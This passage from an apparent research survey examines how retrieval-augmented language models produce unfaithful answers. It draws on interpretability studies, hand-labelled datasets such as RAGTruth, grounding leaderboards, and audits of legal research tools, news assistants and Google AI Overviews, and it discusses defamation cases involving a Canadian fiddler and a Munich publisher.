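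The experiments on attention heads used small open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Jeripity Venkata cites this work to explain the behaviour of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but researchers outside the companies can't run the same tests on closed models. Override is nearly absent in those two models when they have only a document, which may reflect a different balance between the same components or a different mechanism.

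### Keeping details with the right subject

To avoid conflation, a model must keep each detail attached to the person or thing it describes. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model gives an entity and its attribute a shared internal label, called a binding ID. When the researchers swapped the stored vectors of two attributes, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so it was matching them by label rather than by position in the text.

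*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) later found a more complicated system. The researchers gave nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked what one person loved. A model could find Ann's answer by her position in the list, by her name or by a direct pointer to "pie". To separate these methods, the researchers took the model's internal state from a run on one list and inserted it into a run on another. They arranged the lists so that each method would lead to a different answer.

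When the list had 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's outputs, and many of its other outputs were items close to the right position. The models compensated by relying more on the name and the direct pointer. A formula combining all three closely reproduced the models' next-word probabilities.

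This may explain errors about namesakes. If a model falls back on names when many passages make positions unreliable, the name wouldn't help it distinguish two women called Ruth Calder. The experiment can't confirm this, because every item in its lists was different.

When a model gives the wrong pairing, the right one may still be present in its vectors. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 open models eight pairs of words, then 64 random tokens, and asked for the partner of one word. They trained a probe to read the correct partner from the model's internal state. On questions a model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. When they changed only which word they asked about, the probe's answer usually changed with it, so the probe wasn't just detecting the most recent word.

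The researchers then pushed the model's internal state towards the probe's answer, without using the correct one. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average, though the intervention also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. This shows that what the probe detects influences the model's answers, rather than merely correlating with them. The finding's practical value is uncertain, because the task used single-word answers and the better models rarely failed (Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time).

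*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found a related gap between the information a model holds and the information it uses. Qwen3-32B was given descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or ambition. While processing one character's description, the model kept that character's trait in one part of its vectors and the previous character's trait in another. It used the second part to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits, but not to answer direct questions such as who was tall.

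The limitation appears in sentences that attach two facts to the same word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Open models performed near chance on questions about such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly. Newer models may therefore have better ways of binding.

Wrong bindings can also lead to wrong actions. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested agents on office tasks and found that none chose the wrong tool, but some emailed the wrong person named Alex.

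### Signals that a name is familiar

Researchers studying absence hallucination have looked for the point at which a model determines whether it can answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. It tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

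Across all four entity types, one feature responded almost only to known entities, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question, and could make it refuse one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced the attention of the heads that normally fetch facts about a name. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

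*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a comparable circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer about him until Anthropic's researchers activated signals of familiarity, after which it made things up. In another case, without such interference, the model named a paper that a researcher hadn't written, apparently because recognising the researcher's name suppressed the default refusal.

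A model's familiarity with a name is therefore a poor guide to whether it has the particular fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) uses the spread of a model's internal activity to distinguish familiarity with an entity from factual reliability, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines the choice between answering and abstaining. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for single feed-forward neurons that respond to one entity. It found candidates in seven models, but suppressing or activating them affected recall clearly and consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B.

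All of these experiments concern what a model has in memory, but a retrieval system has to recognise when its documents lack the answer. The two may interact, because retrieved pages about four kinds of horse armor could make a fifth kind seem familiar to the model. That would fit the drop in abstention after repeated searching, but the link is a guess because the circuit studies didn't supply retrieved pages.

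### How much a probe can do without the context

A probe that separates supported answers from unsupported ones seems to show that the model registers the difference. But "30 days" is right for one shop and wrong for another, so a genuine check needs the page. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested in 2026 whether such probes really depend on it. They fed existing answers through a model and trained probes on its internal states under three conditions:

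- the answer alone
- the question and the answer
- the question, the retrieved context and the answer

If a probe is as accurate with the answer alone as with the full input, its accuracy doesn't come from comparing the answer with the context. It may have learned wording that is common among the false answers in that dataset.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the false answers from the question, the context and the true answer, and a probe given only the answer worked nearly as well as one given the full input. On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions with long documents, a probe given the full input reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The answer alone provided 80.6% of the improvement over guessing. For example, if half the answers were false, guessing would score 0.50 and a probe given only the answer would score about 0.88.

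On TruthfulQA, which has human-written answers and no retrieved documents, the answer alone was much less useful, and adding the question helped a little. To check for simpler faults in the procedure, the researchers shuffled the true and false labels in one control and replaced the answers with meaningless strings in another. The results indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers.

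In the audit, the full input still did better than the answer alone on PHANTOM, so probes may make some use of the context. But the audit shows that a high score is weak evidence that a probe checks the answer against the context unless someone also reports the result for the answer alone. ReDeEP and the probes in SIRIN need the same test on RAGTruth. A probe that has learned one collection's wording should also do badly on another, and *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that HalluRAG, an earlier probe for retrieval systems, did much worse when moved to a different collection.

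Some errors may leave no distinctive trace in a model's internal states. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) finds that these states reveal errors unconnected with the question, but not those based on a familiar association, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Wrongly giving "30 days" as a return limit is also an error based on a familiar association.

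### Which failures have a known mechanism

A mechanism requires more than a measurement that goes up when the error occurs. Someone must also change a component and show that the error becomes more or less common. By that standard, the evidence for the five failures is uneven:

| Failure | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric override | Mechanism identified in small open models | The same head can help or hinder, depending on the prompt |
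| Conflation | Mechanism identified for pairing items in artificial lists | No test on passages about namesakes |
| Absence hallucination | Mechanism identified for questions without documents | No test with irrelevant retrieved pages |
| Context interpolation | Correlate only, from ReDeEP's scores | RAGTruth's unfaithful answers mix made-up details with contradictions |
| Temporal confusion | Neither, apart from cases that are also override | No test that varied the date of a fact or today's date |

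The test closest to temporal confusion is a variant of the word-pair task in which a later instruction replaces an earlier pairing, much as a new page replaces an old one. The main finding of Ravulapalli and colleagues is that the right pairing often remains inside the model when the answer is wrong, but they report that this does not hold in the variant.

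## Hand-labelled answers and how often each failure appears

An experiment that provokes a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. To estimate the frequency, researchers collect answers that models wrote from ordinary documents, and people mark every part the documents don't support.

### From an answer to a list of labels

Labelling usually means splitting an answer into claims, comparing each claim with the context and recording the result. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate this with a question about the rules for a free trial. Their context has four short sentences. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension, only new users who verify their identity are eligible, the trial lasts 14 days, and eligible users may request one extension of seven days. The answer contains five claims:

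| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Only new users are eligible |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Users must verify their identity |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Supported | The context gives this figure |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Supported | It follows from three sentences together |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | The context has nothing on support |

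One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to mark the whole answer as unfaithful. Whoever splits the answer into claims has to keep words such as "not" or "in 2024", because dropping them changes the meaning.

Automatic judges follow the same steps. In Yu and colleagues' detector, a language model first splits each sentence into claims without seeing the context, so the context can't influence the wording. It then compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence stretches of the context, and finally with the whole context in case the evidence is spread out. Like other claim-by-claim checks, it can still miss conflation.

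The researchers tested the detector on 2,675 answers that people had labelled. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it caught 92.0% of the unfaithful answers, and 78.1% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful. With GLM-4.7 as the judge, it caught 99.2%, but only 66.3% of its flags were right. These figures imply that GLM-4.7 flagged about 27% more answers than GPT-4o mini did, so changing only the judge can change a measured error rate by about a quarter.

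### RAGTruth

The founding collection for retrieval-augmented generation is RAGTruth. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six models 2,965 tasks, which produced 17,790 answers. A third of the tasks were everyday questions with three retrieved passages each. The others asked for a description of a restaurant or bar from its database entry and customer reviews, or for a summary of a news article. Two people labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. They sorted the errors into four types:

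- **Evident conflict.** The database entry shows that a restaurant doesn't take reservations, and the description has it taking them.
- **Subtle conflict.** A reviewer complains that the restaurant is always crowded, and the description places it "in a crowded area".
- **Evident baseless information.** The entry lists takeaway food, and the description adds delivery.
- **Subtle baseless information.** A reviewer praises the happy hour, and the description gives its times as 4 pm to 7 pm daily.

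The table shows the share of answers with at least one error, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Under 5% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% |

Across all tasks and models, 43.1% of answers contained an error. The models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, and the differences between tasks are more informative. Some errors in business descriptions came from blank database fields, which models often read as "no", for example by taking a missing Wi-Fi entry to mean that a restaurant had no Wi-Fi. This is a form of premise denial, and it accounted for 59% of GPT-4's errors in that task.

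Models added baseless information much more often than they contradicted their sources, especially when answering questions. This suggests that context interpolation was more common than parametric override. The labellers marked 29% of the errors in answers to questions as possibly true.

The four types describe how an error relates to the source and how noticeable it is, so they correspond only loosely to the five failures. The invented happy-hour times are a clear case of context interpolation. In another source text, a couple divorced in 1968, and the woman had no contact with the surviving members of the man's band until a premiere in 2006. The model wrote that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere together. Niu and colleagues classify this as baseless information, but the model seems to have produced it by joining two real events, as happens in conflation.

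### Errors the first labellers missed

RAGTruth's labellers missed many errors. A later project, RAGTruth++, relabelled 408 of the answers and raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published a revision of the labels for the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set. A language model flagged 1,546 answers as mislabelled, and two of the researchers then reviewed each one. They found errors in 676 answers that the original labellers had marked as error-free.

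The revision added 3,540 errors, which the researchers sorted by type:

| Type of added error | Share | Nearest of the five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% | Context interpolation, in part |
| Numeric or logical slip | 25.4% | None, unless the model mixed figures from different chunks |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | None |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% | Parametric override |
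| Other | 10.3% | Unclear |

In the example of a numeric slip, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". It attached the total to the wrong group. This resembles conflation, except that both numbers came from the same passage. Nothing in the answer came from memory, and the source was not missing any details.

Stating an inference as fact changes the certainty of a claim. One article discussed whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and noted that the fraternity would have to establish damages. The model wrote that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". Such errors and the numeric slips together make up 43% of those added, and none of the five names fits them well.

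Unsupported generalisation is closer to interpolation, but the model stretches a detail in the source instead of filling a gap. For example, a source described one country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the model called it "a common route". The clearest match is interference from prior knowledge. In one example, the source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe" and the model wrote "John Doe", the usual placeholder name. Memory is only the likely cause, since nobody tested what the model would write without the source.

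These shares describe the errors that the first labellers missed, which are probably subtler than errors in general. They also don't measure how common the remaining failures are. RAGTruth's summaries and business descriptions always came with a relevant source, so absence hallucination had little chance to occur in them. Neither set of error types includes temporal confusion.

Errors that the human labellers missed also affect the scores of automatic judges. In the original study, GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the answers that people had marked as unfaithful, but only 46.9% of its flags matched the human labels. Some of those apparent false alarms were presumably real errors.

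### Evidence that is absent, misaligned or overridden

*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures without human labels, by comparing models' answers with and without retrieved documents. The study split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA into about 35,000 smaller questions, called facets. Each model answered every facet three times: once told to use only the retrieved evidence, once given the evidence without that restriction, and once given no evidence.

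A small language model then estimated whether each retrieved chunk supported the answer. If *a* is the answer and *c* a chunk, the score is

faith(*a*, *c*) = P(*c* entails *a*) − P(*c* contradicts *a*),

which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers used these scores and the pattern of successes to put each facet into one of five groups. Three of the groups are failures:

- Evidence is absent if the search finds nothing relevant and the model abstains when restricted to the evidence.
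- It is misaligned if the chunks are on the right topic but contradict the answer or fail to support it.
- It is overridden if the search finds relevant chunks and the model fails when restricted to them, but succeeds when it can use its memory.

| Model | Absent, medical / HotpotQA | Misaligned | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6% / 14.7% | 22.3% / 0.7% | 12.5% / 32.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2% / 2.8% | 0.2% / 0.7% | 34.4% / 43.6% |
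| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% / 2.0% | 0.2% / 2.7% | 38.2% / 47.1% |

In the remaining cases, the evidence corrected the model's answer or the model was right in all three conditions. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore good evidence four to seven times as often as the search fails to find it.

The definition of "overridden" is too broad to support that conclusion. In the paper's example, one facet is whether Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, an American college football award. The model declined to answer when restricted to the evidence, but correctly answered yes when allowed to use its memory. The researchers label this as overridden evidence, but they also note that the evidence was insufficient to fully support the answer. A model that answers from memory because the evidence is insufficient supplies missing information rather than contradicting a document, so this isn't parametric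 override as defined here.

The differences between models are another reason for caution. All three received the same facets and used the same search system, so the share with no relevant evidence should have been about the same for each. On the medical questions, it was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.1% for Llama, so the label must depend partly on how a model responds, not only on what the search found. These figures don't conflict with the 8.1% for prior knowledge in the revised RAGTruth, because the two studies counted different things.

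### How far labellers agree

Two people can agree on many labels by chance. If each marks 90% of answers as faithful at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more.

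RAGTruth's labellers agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, and 78.8% of the time on the exact words at fault. If each labeller marked about 43% of answers as unfaithful, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, so the first figure gives a kappa of about 0.83. The later revisions show that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because two careful readers can overlook the same error.

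Annotators can also reach a high kappa when labelling types of error. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya studied a system that retrieves facts from a user's past conversations. Three annotators sorted its results on 500 questions using four types of memory error (commission, omission, distortion and confabulation) and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. If the four types were equally common, that would mean about 93% raw agreement.

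Omissions and confabulations should be easy to tell apart. An omission is a response stating that the answer couldn't be retrieved, while a confabulation is a made-up answer, which can occur even when the right answer is in the context. It is harder to decide whether a made-up detail is an interpolation or an absence hallucination. The system's accuracy was only 24.9%, so the annotators had many errors to sort.

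Agreement was lower in a scheme with more types. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to plant errors of 11 types in correct texts. Two annotators agreed 80.56% of the time on whether each planted error fitted its intended type and met some further criteria. Choosing among the 11 types without a suggestion would presumably be harder. One type covers confusion between "time periods, individuals, or events", so it includes both temporal confusion and much of conflation.

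None of these studies measured how often annotators agree on the five labels used here. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since Leung and colleagues' classifier usually disagreed with their own labels for error type, but that compares a model with people rather than people with each other. A proper test would give each annotator the retrieved chunks, the model's answer without those chunks, and any earlier versions of the documents. Because one answer can be both an override and a temporal confusion, annotators should decide on each label separately, and researchers should report a kappa for each. Annotators would probably disagree most about the boundary between interpolation and absence.

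### Grounding leaderboards

Leaderboards test newer models than the labelled collections do, but they usually report only one rate. FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request that it should answer from that document. In the first version, which Google DeepMind (2024) released with 1,719 examples, three language models judged whether a response adequately answered the request, and then whether the document supported it. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score, 83.6%.

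Google later revised the test and its judges. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the leader on 25 March 2026, with 76.17%. That ranking predates the models of late 2026. Because the judges had changed, the lower score doesn't show that models got worse. Google also averages the grounding score with three others, including one for answering from memory. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had the best average but scored below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. The average would have misled someone choosing between the two for work with documents.

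The leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems, measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarise articles. In late 2025, Vectara replaced its test articles with a larger and harder set. The rate covers only the articles a model summarises, so readers also need to check what share it declined. Suppose one model summarises 1,000 articles and makes errors in 80, a rate of 8%. A second model would make the same errors but declines 100 of the articles, including 50 of those 80. Its rate is 30 out of 900, or 3.3%.

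When Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's commercial detector against their revised labels, 89.4% of its flags were right, but it caught only 60.8% of the unfaithful answers. A leaderboard that relies on a detector that misses so many errors will make every model look more faithful than it is. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tries to improve on such detectors by showing a language-model judge examples of errors that people have labelled.

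Even with a perfect judge, the score wouldn't show which type of failure occurred. Two chatbots could each get 10% of answers wrong, one because it invents postage terms and the other because it repeats last year's return limit. They would have the same score, but their developers would need to fix different things. Both leaderboards also give the model the document, so they don't test what happens when a search finds nothing relevant.

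*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) gives a model a short brief on the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, with figures such as population already calculated. It labels each claim in the reply by whether it came from the brief or from training, and separately by whether it was correct, so the labels distinguish true facts recalled from training from false ones. Each case also includes a false statement that the brief refutes, and is repeated ten times because a model's replies vary. Across sixteen set-ups of open models, how well a model resisted the false statement depended more on its family and generation than on its size, and was partly independent of how well it read the brief.

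## Audits of products in use and cases that reached the courts

Auditors test a finished product, such as a legal research tool or a search engine's summaries, by asking it questions and grading the answers. The results reflect the company's documents, search, prompt and model working together. Auditors normally see the answer and its citations but not the chunks that the model received, so they can measure how often a product goes wrong much better than they can explain why.

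### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, introduced RAG tools in late 2023 and early 2024 and promoted retrieval as a solution to made-up answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't choose questions to suit a result. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise.

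The researchers tested Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) and Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (also Thomson Reuters) from 23 to 27 May. They graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key claims. Another grader regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77).

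| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate was close to that of Lexis+ AI only because most of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers, so it often had little to answer from. Westlaw's answers were 60% longer on average than those of Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

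These rates don't measure faithfulness as defined here. Magesh and colleagues required an answer to rest on the law that governs the question, so they counted an accurate report of an overruled decision as a hallucination. They judged that an inapplicable source contributed to 38% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 23% of those from Westlaw and 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI. Some of these answers probably reported the inapplicable source accurately.

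The other main causes were poor retrieval, which contributed to 47%, 20% and 34% of hallucinations in the same order, and errors of reasoning, which contributed to 28%, 61% and 49%. A single answer could have several causes. These categories help to locate the faulty stage, but each combines several of the five failures:

- Poor retrieval can lead to absence hallucination or to an answer about a neighbouring subject. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.
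- An inapplicable source may come from the wrong state or the wrong decade, so the category mixes temporal confusion with errors unrelated to dates.
- Errors of reasoning include misread passages and could include parametric override, which has no category of its own. In one case, Westlaw attributed to a court a promise about intellectual property that the defendant had made.

The rates describe the products as they were in spring 2024. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during the study, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after they finished testing the first. They also deliberately chose difficult questions, and they don't present their figures as the error rate in everyday legal work.

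### One wrong answer by two routes

Some individual legal answers show more about the failures than the rates do. The US Supreme Court once judged abortion laws by whether they placed an "undue burden" on the person seeking an abortion, but it abandoned that standard in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the standard still applied. It cited three articles that all discuss the 2022 reversal, including one whose title refers to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. This is temporal confusion. It also looks like parametric override, but the tool lists only the documents, not the passages the model received. If the model received only a passage describing the old standard, its answer was faithful to its context.

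Lexis+ AI made the same mistake in a preliminary test, which the researchers left out of their results. It relied on a decision that no court had overturned but that described the old standard. Because the answer followed its source, the sorting procedure used here gives it no label. An audit that recorded only whether answers were right would treat the two errors as identical. Changing the model or its prompt may fix the other product's error, but fixing Lexis+ AI's requires a search that recognises when a valid decision relies on abandoned law.

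A single document can contain both the old fact and the new one. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as being in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. The decision summarises the law before the ruling, and the answer included only the summary.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its answer first, then adds citations but leaves out those to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter makes the statements most likely to be wrong the hardest to check.

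Lexis+ AI also produced a clear absence hallucination. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, the tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. The researchers think the search matched the word "judge" and the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther. The link led to a real case, so the citation met the company's narrow standard for "hallucination-free" even though the answer was wrong.

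### News answers from four assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader audit in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers to news questions in 14 languages. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports a sample of 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

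According to the EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Including those with only minor issues, 81% of answers had a problem.

Gemini did far worse than the other three assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the sample, the others averaged about 35%. Most of the difference came from sourcing. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in under 25% for each of the others. It also reports that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, compared with 37% in the later one.

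The accuracy figure includes both "hallucinated details and outdated information", so it combines context interpolation with temporal confusion, and presumably includes overrides and conflations as well. The sourcing figure covers errors that none of the five names describes, such as reporting a fact correctly from one broadcaster's page but crediting it to another, or providing a link that doesn't work. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC has separate entries for made-up links, false claims about whether a source is available, and wrong attribution of syndicated stories. Those entries would help a newsroom correct its citations, but they wouldn't show whether the assistant had drawn a claim from memory.

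Absence hallucination is especially hard to identify in such an audit. If an assistant invents a detail about yesterday's vote, the reviewer can't tell whether the search found nothing or found a good report that lacked the detail. The canary study of commercial products avoided this problem because its researchers supplied the documents themselves.

### Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is the generated summary that Google places above its search results, with links to supporting pages. Google has said these summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested this claim using 55,393 trending searches entered between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

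The researchers downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each overview into claims and compare each claim with all of those pages. They obtained verdicts on 98,020 claims. The examples below come from their data, and the last column relates each label to the five failures.

| Label | Share | Example | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A director won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page reports | Conflation, if the pages cover two people |
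| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10.30 pm, a time that one page gives for 2025 | Temporal confusion |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | A film dates from 2024, while the pages give both 2023 and 2024 | A choice between conflicting sources |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, while a page explains that it will only loop around it | Parametric override or a misreading |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which no page mentions | Context interpolation or absence hallucination |

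Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, which gives 11.0% of claims. As in RAGTruth, added information was more common than contradiction. The legal and news audits count answers instead of claims. By that measure the result looks much worse, since 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Most of these had just a few, and only 2.7% of overviews had fewer than half their claims supported. The headline rates for the legal tools, the news assistants and Google are therefore not directly comparable.

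The figure of 11.0% is probably too high for two reasons. First, the researchers didn't download pages from social media or YouTube, although Google often cited them. If those pages supported every Incorrect or Omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Second, Google takes current temperatures from live data, but the researchers' program often fetched the cited forecast hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims appeared to be supported.

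The method also can't detect some errors. The Oscars example counts as supported, although a time given for one year's ceremony is weak evidence about the next. Conflation is even easier to miss, because the same kind of claim-by-claim check gave the merged biography of the two Ruth Calders a perfect score. The step that splits overviews into claims also missed about 17% of the facts in a hand-checked sample.

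In that check, two people reviewed 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. But they judged each claim against the same references the model had matched to it, so the check is less informative about evidence the model had overlooked.

About half the searches concerned sport and all came from one location in the United States, so they were not typical of what people ask. In this sample, health claims had the best support, at 94.8%. The quality of the cited sites had little connection with whether their pages supported the claims, so sending the model to more reputable sites wouldn't by itself make its summaries faithful.

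The study also does not establish whether the claims were true. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on medical questions, measures support and accuracy separately. One model checks statements against the citations, and another grades the answers on criteria written by physicians. This could identify an overview that faithfully reports a poor source, which the claim-by-claim audit would count as a success.

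### The fiddler and the other MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, had a concert planned for 19 December 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax. The community's leaders cancelled it after reading an AI Overview that falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. According to MacIsaac, the overview also placed him on the national sex offender registry, though he was not on it.

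The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) attributes the error to a blend of MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. After Google had stopped showing an AI biography for MacIsaac's name alone, searching for his name together with a town connected to the other man still produced the words "convicted of sexual assault". Adding the town would have brought more pages about the other man into the results, so this is good evidence that the two men were conflated, although nobody outside Google has seen which pages the model received.

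Google's spokesperson replied that AI Overviews change frequently to show the most helpful information, and that the company uses cases in which its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve its systems. In December, MacIsaac said that Google had apologised, the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported, but the lawsuit he filed in February 2026 alleges that Google did not apologise or fully retract the statements, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM.

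MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, arguing that it was responsible for a defective design. He ended the suit on 29 July 2026. The notice gave no reason, and Google did not respond to questions, as Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. No court tested the claims, so the case does not establish whether Google was liable. The harm is better documented, because the First Nation publicly apologised and acknowledged that it had cancelled the concert because of incorrect information, in a message quoted in iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*.

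### Two publishers in Munich

A German court has examined a similar error in detail. In January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, billed them after phone calls that never took place and often changed its name to avoid detection. The overview also linked the publisher to other companies with a bad reputation. The publisher and its subsidiary applied for an injunction.

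In LG München I (2026), the judges compared the overview with the pages it linked to, as a faithfulness check requires. They found that none of the pages connected the two publishers with the other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and it didn't mention the publishers. This is conflation, because the overview attached accusations against one business to the name of another.

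Google argued that it was only running a search engine that automatically displays other people's information. It said it should therefore be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation, and that the publishers' complaint had not shown one. It pointed to customers' complaints on review sites about name changes and about paid subscriptions that never arrived, so some of the statements may have had a basis in retrieved pages. It also argued that readers can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly, and that the disputed text no longer appeared.

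The court rejected most of this. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because overviews arrange and evaluate material in their own words, and this one contained statements that appeared in none of the results. They reasoned that Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the publishers complained in February. They also found that the links did not excuse Google, because the overview was understandable on its own, gave readers no reason to doubt it, and would be of little use if they had to check every link.

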